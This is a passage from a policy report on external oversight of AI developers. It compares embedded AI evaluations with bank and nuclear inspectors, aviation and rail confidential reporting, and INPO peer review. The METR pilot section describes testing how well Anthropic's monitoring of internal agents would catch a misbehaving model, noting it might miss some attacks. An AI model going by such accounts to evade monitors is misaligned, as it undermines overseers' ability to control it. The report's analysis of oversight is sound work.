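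### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Regulators in other industries already place people inside companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners permanently at those with assets above $500 billion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. The nuclear industry also runs its own peer inspections.

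These arrangements address many of the developers' worries in practical ways. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, the bank provides a lockable office, and the inspectors can read relevant systems but not change them. They agree on the scope and timetable beforehand. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, limits its inspectors to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The country may send someone to accompany them and can object to a particular inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. But the agency can inspect without notice.

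The same industries have rules to keep inspectors from becoming too close to the companies they inspect. Resident nuclear inspectors rotate between plants. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year after leaving the job before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

These examples show that secrecy and close inspection can coexist, which answers one of the main objections to embedded assessments. They are weaker evidence that voluntary assessments will work, because bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal authority. A bank can't replace its examiners after a harsh report the way an AI developer can replace an invited evaluator.

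### METR's pilot at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment of an AI developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses in some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrict its internal AI agents. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave him substantial access to systems and information, and its staff answered his questions throughout.

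Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic, which fixed some of them, one within a day. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. He judged that the monitoring would very likely catch at least some attacks by a badly misbehaving model, probably within days or weeks, but not every attack.

Anthropic received his full 26-page report. Only some METR staff saw it, in redacted form, which limited how well his colleagues could check the work. METR published a short account in March and more detailed findings in May. Neither describes a procedure for taking a serious concern to Anthropic's leadership if the responsible team had refused to act, or any assessment of what happened after the monitoring raised an alarm.

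The pilot is good evidence that a skilled outsider can find new faults quickly when a company cooperates. It provides less evidence about independence, because the findings did not seriously embarrass Anthropic. METR reported in October 2026 that a similar exercise at OpenAI also found gaps in monitoring.

### The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). The evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged employee-like access the same day.

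A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving such access and would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It explained that some information about its safety work could help attackers or competitors, so evaluators would examine the evidence and share their conclusions. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, although Anthropic applies them to its own evaluators.

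OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November for the first phase of its own programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the planned investigations but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention that pledge. Mowshowitz hoped the first phase would lead to the fuller version.

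Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Apollo suggests building each assessment around a specific safety claim that the evaluators try to confirm or refute, and reporting the outcome publicly. This would make the results easier to interpret, but evaluators would also need time for problems that the developer has made no claim about.

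### When a court asks for the report

An embedded assessment produces frank documents about a company's failings, which litigants may later seek. Charnock and colleagues cite Capital One, an American bank that had a data breach. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer therefore can't assume that an outsider's report will stay private just because the developer agreed to the investigation.

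If an agent later damaged a customer's records, the customer's lawyers could use the finding of 60% to argue that the company knew its monitoring was weak. They might also find it easier to obtain internal papers that the company shared with its evaluators, such as board minutes and incident reports. A company that fears this may share less or refuse to take part. While assessments remain voluntary, the companies that agree to them take on a legal risk that the others avoid.

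Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators tell the developer about any legal demand, unless the law forbids it. They also propose that evaluators ask the court for a *protective order*, which limits who may see a document and how they may use it. Confidentiality agreements and redaction can keep details out of public reports. The parties can also let lawyers review the evaluators' notes or have a third party hold them.

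None of these measures guarantees that the documents stay out of court. A confidentiality agreement can stop evaluators from volunteering information, but it does not override a court order. Keeping fewer notes would reduce the legal risk but leave less evidence. The recommended detailed reports would also make many of the findings available to any lawyer. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since the purpose of an assessment is to discover problems. A legal requirement covering every developer would at least keep careful companies from being the only ones exposed.

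### What companies must do, and what they have promised

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" in situations that the Code specifies, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). The commitment covers model evaluations, which are narrower than an examination of how a company runs its monitoring or makes decisions about safety.

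Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, focuses on the company's conduct. It requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with that part of the Act. Because the audit is annual, a company cannot choose to be audited only when it is convenient. But compliance is a limited test, because a company that promises little in its framework could keep every promise and still have weak safeguards.

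The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) of 29 September 2026, companies pledged to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). They are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

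A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Desai adds that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that invited specialists to test its live systems for months and one that hired a firm to read its policies for a week would both have kept the promise.

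### Who pays the auditor

In the simplest arrangement, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies do for their accounts. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the energy company Enron, which also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud to protect the relationship, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions. Evaluators of language models may be more vulnerable to this pressure than Andersen was, because many are small organisations that would struggle to replace a lost client. Their staff may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later.

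Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The spending figures Koivula and Tlaie used in July 2025, $19 billion to $100 billion, put the contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million a company, similar to what large American firms pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set standards for assessors and rotate them among companies. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial money.

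A pooled fund would remove an assessor's fear of losing a particular client, but the industry as a whole would still have influence, because companies that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing unless a law required them to pay. The fund would also need a way to secure access for the assessors it selected. If a company could refuse any of them, they would still have a reason to avoid offending it.

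Anthropic has proposed legislation that deals with selection more directly. Within six months of the rules taking effect, developers of the most powerful models would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the most lenient evaluator. The rules would have to explain how evaluators can be paid and still have no financial ties to the developer. A common fund is one possible answer.

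### Who checks the auditor

Even a well-paid, independent auditor may be incompetent. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. These firms must disclose in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

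They also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (distinct from the access levels AL1 to AL3), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. At the second, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. Each report would also list the assumptions behind its conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse once those assumptions no longer held.

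An oversight body would make it harder for a company to fulfil its promises with a superficial audit, but it would need its own experts, and few are available. Accreditation could also favour large firms with experience documenting procedures at the expense of small groups skilled at making models fail. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that do or could perform such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in how demand for audits grows.

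The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, published best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. Such guidance can help evaluators who are willing to follow it improve their work, but it doesn't give anyone the power to remove evaluators who do poor work.

### The independence of the US government's testing centre

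A government body could test models without taking companies' money, and could help judge the auditors. The US candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since then.

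The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House had recently become closer, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

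Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that displease the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance with the accord, so the centre's role in that monitoring is unclear. More money would let the centre test more models, but outsiders could not use the results to check a developer's or auditor's claims unless it started publishing again.

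## Aviation and rail: why confidential reporting worked in one and not the other

Even an evaluator who works in a company's office sees only part of what goes wrong. The people who do the work see more, including mistakes that nearly caused harm, but they may keep quiet if they could lose their jobs for reporting honestly. Since 1976, people in US aviation have been able to report such mistakes in confidence. A later scheme for US railroads copied this one, and the same government agency receives the reports, but nearly all the largest freight railroads have stayed out.

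### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks before, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but the FAA did not know what to do with the information, according to AOPA, a pilots' association.

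The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975 and received no reports in six months. It can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots who reported mistakes would have given it evidence against themselves. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive reports and suggested NASA, which had aviation researchers and no power over pilots. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes NASA as an "honest broker". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA and run by NASA, opened in April 1976.

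### One report's path

In *Safe for Whom*, published by CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report about a flight in California. A controller told Accascina to stay out of the controlled airspace around a busy airport, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. Accascina thought the plane was cleared to enter and briefly crossed the edge of the airspace. Nobody was hurt, but the same misunderstanding could happen again in heavier traffic.

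Anyone can file such a report, including controllers, mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of the 8,846 reports that arrived in February 2026. A strip at the top of the form has the reporter's name and contact details. Two analysts, typically experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They look for reports of crimes and accidents, which confidentiality does not cover. NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.

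With any other report, an analyst may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. This would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. NASA then stamps the identification strip with the date, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete everything else that could identify the people involved. If the report merits fuller analysis, they code it by type of event, combine it with other accounts of the same event and add it to a public database. NASA destroys the originals. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality since NASA took over the program.

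When a report points to a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA warns whoever is responsible, such as an airport or the FAA, but it cannot order them to act. By April 2026 it had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 warnings, about one for every 280 reports. Many of the other reports supply material for research and for a public monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

Many of the hazards are mundane. A 2023 warning about Los Angeles airport concerned taxiway markings that were hard to see in bad weather. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that crews would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. An inspector checking only for compliance would have found nothing wrong. Another warning led the FAA to discover that two of its charts gave different directions for aircraft to circle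 while waiting near a navigation beacon. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation and activity in the cockpit during critical stages of flight.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. That alone would not help a pilot whose mistake had already shown up on a controller's radar, so the FAA also offers a waiver. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if all four of these conditions hold:

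1. The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a case that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person committed a violation in the five years before the event.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

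The returned strip proves that the pilot filed a report. The FAA can still record a violation, and that finding would rule out another waiver for five years. This makes the scheme hard to abuse, but a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the violation still has a strong reason to file promptly. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

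After an accident, a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates what happened, determines the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't write safety regulations or punish those responsible. It invites organisations with relevant technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, to join the fact-finding as *parties*. They supply engineers and other specialists, but the Board excludes lawyers and insurers and reaches its own conclusions. The parties may have reasons to blame others, but the Board would struggle to understand a new aircraft without help from the people who built it.

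The NTSB investigates accidents in both aviation and rail, so having an independent investigator can't explain why confidential reporting took hold in only one of them. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet with 177 people aboard in January 2024, the NTSB found that four bolts meant to secure the panel had been missing when the manufacturer delivered the aircraft. After a trainee at the freight railroad CSX died in a fall, the NTSB made recommendations to the regulator, CSX and the other large freight railroads, and published its evidence along with the report, according to its *CSX Trainee's Fatal Fall Highlights Gaps in Rail Industry Safety, Training*.

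### The railroads' version

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, began the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) as a pilot in 2007. Railroads call a near miss, such as a train exceeding a temporary speed limit, a *close call*.

Unlike in the aviation scheme, an employer has to join C3RS before its staff can take part. The railroad signs an agreement with the FRA, and usually with its unions, that sets out whom the scheme protects and when. Employees typically have three working days to report a close call to NASA. NASA removes the identifying details, waits at least 30 days and passes the report to a *peer review team* of managers, union representatives and an FRA inspector. The team looks for the cause and recommends a remedy, and the railroad's management decides whether to adopt it.

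The employer's role in a reporting scheme depends on who can punish a mistake. The FAA can waive its own penalties without asking an airline. Train drivers also risk punishment by the railroad, which can suspend or dismiss staff and which federal rules normally require to revoke a driver's certification after certain errors. Only the railroad can promise not to discipline its employees.

By August 2022, 23 of nearly 800 railroads had joined the close call system, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. These members employed about 23% of the eligible workers, which is a better measure of participation because many US railroads are tiny. None of the seven largest freight railroads, known as Class I, belonged. Two of them, Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific, had taken part in the pilot and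 left.

GAO asked fourteen non-members why they stayed out.

| Reason | Railroads giving it |
|---|---|
| They had their own reporting systems | 10, including all seven Class I railroads |
| They objected to the limits on discipline | 6 |
| Reports took too long to arrive | 5 |
| They doubted that reports would stay confidential | 5 |

An internal system can be faster, but it keeps lessons inside one company, as happened with United's warning in 1974. The complaint about delay is fair for routine reports, though NASA alerts a railroad to urgent hazards within about five days. Confidentiality is a harder problem for small railroads, where colleagues can often guess who filed a report. One large railroad also worried that the FRA inspector on the team might use information from the team in later inspections.

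Some members got little from the scheme. One passenger railroad received five reports in about three years, and a small freight line received one. One report read, in full, "I was speeding," which gave the team no details to analyze. NASA tries to phone reporters for more detail, but some do not answer calls from an unknown number.

### Promises after East Palestine

In February 2023 a Norfolk Southern train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The following month all the Class I railroads pledged to join C3RS, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. They wanted changes to the program first, but a working group of railroads, unions and officials could not agree on them in two years of talks. The FRA disbanded the group in March 2025.

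One of the main disputes was over discipline. Railroad representatives called C3RS a "get-out-of-jail-free" scheme, according to Vince Verna of the train drivers' union, who sat on the working group. He told CBS News that it was "a don't-shoot-the-messenger program" (*Railroad companies fail to join safety program after toxic Ohio derailment*). The railroads' worry about repeat offenders is reasonable, since C3RS does not apply the FAA's five-year condition in every case. But it excludes wilful violations, drug and alcohol offences, and events that injure anyone.

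The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated on 24 August 2026, has 21 entries. GAO's 2022 list had 18, counting six small railroads under common ownership as one. Membership has grown slightly, but the only Class I freight railroad on the list is Norfolk Southern, with a pilot. BNSF, which had also run a partial trial, is not listed.

An April 2026 rule wrote the protection against losing certification into regulation, so railroads no longer need a special waiver to join, though joining remains voluntary. In *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026), the Federal Railroad Administration declined the unions' request to require their signature, partly because some railroads have no union. The unions had argued that workers would trust the scheme less without them. A bill in Congress would require Class I railroads and Amtrak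 to take part for two years. The freight railroads' association opposes it, according to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) shows that signing an agreement does not by itself make employees trust a reporting scheme. At the three terminals studied, all at one unnamed railroad, staff doubted that the scheme would protect them. The pilot was due to last 12 months, and the railroad had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year. Some employees had never heard of the pilot, because the introductory sessions were held over two days, between jobs. Each terminal also had its own review team. One team corrected outdated terminology at its own terminal and agreed that other sites probably had the same problem, but did not propose correcting it at those sites.

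### Did reporting make travel safer?

NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable". The scheme opened to all of US aviation at once, so there was no comparable group outside it. Over the following decades, airlines also gained more reliable engines, better training and instruments that warn of high ground, while regulators tightened the rules. Some of these improvements drew on reporting. NASA credits ASRS with contributing early to collision-warning equipment and to training that teaches crews to question one another.

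The number of reports does not help much either. It rose from about 400 a month early on to 8,841 a month in 2023, but this could reflect more traffic or greater trust as easily as more danger. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns users. Fatal crashes are now so rare that a single one can dominate a year's figures. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 15, yet deaths among passengers and crew rose from 268 to 420.

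The best evidence for ASRS comes from individual hazards. At Los Angeles, the warning can be traced from NASA to the airport and on to a promised repair, although nobody knows whether a crash would have happened otherwise. ASRS deserves credit for finding hazards and spreading word of them, but the evidence does not show how much of the long fall in accidents it caused.

Railroads ought to provide a better test, because some joined the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) and others did not. An FRA analysis cited by CBS News found that accidents per million train miles fell about 20% at members after they joined, compared with 3% at non-members. But *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) found that members had lower rates only in some cases and not consistently over time. The study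 could not rule out other safety measures as the cause, and railroads that volunteer may be more careful to begin with. A fall of about 20% can also happen without C3RS. According to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025*, accidents involving human error fell nearly 20% in a single year, with almost every Class I railroad outside the scheme. The association, a lobby group, credits automation and better operating practices.

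Multer and colleagues also examined 232 remedies that came out of the scheme. About 44% were administrative, such as written notices and changes of procedure, and 16% involved engineering. Only one railroad formally tracked whether its remedies worked.

### The conditions for confidential reporting

NASA receives the reports in both industries, so its reputation can't explain the difference. The FAA's failed programme of 1975 suggests that confidential reporting needs a neutral recipient, but the railroads' experience suggests that having one isn't enough.

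The employer's power to refuse probably matters most. This obstacle can be overcome, since airlines sign similar agreements under another FAA scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. But ASRS had an easier start because any pilot could use it from the first day without their employer's agreement. Pilots also have more to gain from the waiver, because controllers may have seen the mistake. Railroad managers never learn of most close calls, so a driver who says nothing will often escape punishment.

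Unions helped in aviation by insisting that reports go to a recipient pilots could trust. Rail unions support C3RS too, but they can withdraw from it. They had temporarily opted out at Amtrak during a bitter contract dispute when a train hit a backhoe at Chester, Pennsylvania, in 2016, killing two workers. The NTSB later said that such a scheme could have prevented the crash. That is hard to prove, but investigators found more than two dozen unsafe conditions, and workers could have reported many of them.

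Shared reputation may also play a part. A plane crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, whereas a company that ships grain has less reason to change its plans after a derailment. In 2022 the members included 9 of 34 passenger railroads but only about 2% of freight railroads, which fits this explanation. However, many passenger railroads are publicly owned, which could explain the difference equally well.

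| Condition | US aviation | US railroads | Language-model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | NASA | NASA, before managers and an inspector see the report | No established counterpart |
| Protection from penalty | FAA waiver | Only at railroads that join | No comparable waiver |
| Others may notice the mistake | Often | Seldom | Seldom, if it happens inside the company |
| Enough people to hide the reporter | Yes | Not at small railroads | Doubtful for small specialist teams |
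| Strong unions | Yes | Yes, but often in conflict with management | Few staff belong to one |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Weaker for freight | Partial |
| Visible results | Public warnings, database and newsletter | Improving, but many lessons stay local | Few so far |

AI developers come closest to meeting the condition of a shared reputation, since a serious failure at one company could bring stricter rules for all. But they also compete to look safer than one another, which gives each a reason to keep its failures quiet. They do not clearly meet any of the other conditions.

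The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would report failures to one another. Accascina supports the idea but points out that SAFE has no public, non-commercial recipient like NASA, and that its lessons might never reach people outside the membership. Wei and Heim (2025) observe in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that fear of fines could deter voluntary reports, so a government regulator would be a poor substitute.

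A reader replied to Accascina that lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get, especially when outsiders are so unlikely to discover a failure themselves. Protecting individual engineers who report honest mistakes would be easier to defend. Immunity for companies might also achieve little. Under C3RS, a railroad generally gets the same protection from FRA penalties as the employee who files the report, but the largest freight railroads still preferred to keep their power to discipline.

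## Nuclear power, medicine and data breaches: peer inspection and compulsory reports

The largest freight railroads stayed out of confidential reporting and could still run trains. US nuclear operators are also free to leave their industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but none has, partly because an operator that left could lose its insurance. INPO collects reports of what went wrong, sends engineers from other companies to inspect each plant, grades the plant and reads out the grades at a meeting of chief executives. Reporting by hospitals and by companies that hold personal data depends more on the law, which protects some reports from lawsuits and makes others compulsory.

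### Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. One of the first leaders of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) recalled that by April and May many people in the industry had decided they needed a way to "help each other focus on safety", according to a transcript held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. A presidential commission on the accident called for strict regulation and told the industry to set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded INPO.

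The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gave the fullest outside account of INPO in 2011, when it considered whether oil companies should set up a similar body. Before the Three Mile Island accident, each nuclear utility had worked in isolation. Afterwards, the utilities saw that another accident at any one of them might turn the public and the government against them all.

Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO had 22 members in January 2025, according to the part it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

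After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators around the world formed a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It was set up to share good practice and lessons, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). INPO runs one of WANO's four regional centres and exchanges event reports with the others, although US export controls have recently limited what it can send abroad.

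### Inspection by people who run other plants

In 2011 an INPO inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities just for that visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It watched operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observed the plant starting up or shutting down.

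The inspectors compare the plant with the best practice they know of, which often goes beyond what federal rules require. They avoid checklists because a plant can meet every item on one and still be badly run. A visiting engineer may recognise a maintenance problem that their own plant has already solved, and may take home a better method. INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

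INPO posts useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name. When it sees similar failures at several plants, it can send every member an event report, and the most serious of these reports set standards that members must meet. INPO then checks whether plants have made the corrections they promised. A nuclear operator is therefore much less free to ignore a lesson than an airport that receives a warning from NASA's aviation scheme.

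INPO has changed its inspections since 2011 and now alternates between full WANO reviews with 18 to 25 experts and smaller visits whose size depends on how well the plant is doing. Between visits, its staff watch each plant's data for signs of decline. This lets INPO concentrate on weak plants, but a strong plant with a hidden problem may get less attention.

### Grades, peer pressure and insurance

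INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At its annual conference in 2011, INPO's president met privately with the 26 utility chief executives and told them the grade of every site. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant serious operating problems and led to a shutdown, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

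Executives took these meetings seriously. One told Claims Journal (2010) that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." The other chief executives understood the technical explanations and had their own reasons to want the plant repaired. They could also lend staff to help.

A poor grade also costs money. Plant owners buy cover for damage on their own sites from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly, which charges lower premiums for plants with top grades. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and the oil spill commission thought the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling that owner's cover.

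INPO did not have this influence from the start. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case established INPO's authority, but only after more than three years and an order from a regulator with legal power.

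### Fewer shutdowns, and the hole at Davis-Besse

An automatic emergency shutdown usually means that something has gone wrong at a reactor. The oil spill commission reports that these shutdowns fell significantly in INPO's first three decades and that the rate of radiation accidents dropped to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows.

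Nobody can say precisely how much of the improvement INPO caused because, as in aviation, there is no comparable group outside the scheme. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. INPO's Jeff Place estimates that even a simple shutdown costs about $10 million, so operators had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. The Peach Bottom case is stronger evidence of INPO's effect than the industry-wide trend, because INPO found that the plant was dangerous and helped to replace its managers.

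INPO's inspections have also missed serious danger. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the vessel that holds the reactor core. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure water, though it did not break.

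The corrosion had developed over several years, while INPO and the NRC were inspecting the plant regularly. The NRC had also let the owner postpone an inspection for several weeks. The industry already knew that leaking boric acid could corrode steel, but sharing that lesson was not enough, because the staff at Davis-Besse did not apply it to their own reactor and the inspectors did not notice this.

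### What the public cannot see

INPO shares a plant's results with utility executives, site managers and the insurer, but not with the public. Its members agree to keep its reports confidential and to avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO argues that employees speak frankly because they trust inspectors to use the information privately and constructively. That is plausible, since engineers who expect their remarks to appear in a newspaper will probably speak more carefully.

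People who live near a plant have to rely on the regulator's ratings, which are less detailed than INPO's. In 2025 the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the highest of its five categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). INPO gave its top grade to only about 40% of sites in 2011. The years and criteria differ, but INPO's scale distinguishes far more finely between good and adequate plants. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

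Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether INPO is too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised it for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. Publishing grades after several years might address part of this criticism and discourage frankness less than publishing them immediately, though employees would still know that their words could eventually influence a public grade.

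If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it tells the owner to report the violation. If the owner does not, INPO must make sure that the NRC is told. This protects the public better than complete secrecy would, but only if INPO's inspectors recognise the violation.

### Why other industries struggle to copy INPO

The oil spill commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute based on INPO's principles, but warned that this would be harder for them than for nuclear operators. Oil companies drill in different places with changing technology, while US nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs. An inspector from a rival oil company might also learn valuable secrets, and companies that agreed on common practices could face claims of breaking competition law.

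Language-model developers resemble the oil companies in these respects. An engineer from one developer who spent two weeks inside another could learn how it trains its models. Nuclear operators now compete in some regions too, but they gain little by hiding how they maintain a pump. Developers could better protect their training methods by using permanent inspectors instead, as in the embedded assessments that some have begun, but they would lose the practical knowledge that visiting engineers bring.

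The commission also insisted on keeping safety inspection separate from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards while campaigning against stricter regulation, and one industry representative complained that its standards reflected the "lowest common denominator". INPO avoids publicity and political work for nuclear power for fear of damaging its credibility.

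Self-policing has failed elsewhere when the government stepped back. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Banks such as Bear Stearns badly underestimated their exposure to a fall in house prices, and four years later the commission's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

Even INPO now has trouble recruiting. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the NRC hadn't settled its rules for small reactors. Others were open to joining later. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections, arguing that the industry already had a strong safety culture. That argument is much weaker for companies that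 have never run a reactor and don't belong to INPO.

### Hospitals and drug manufacturers

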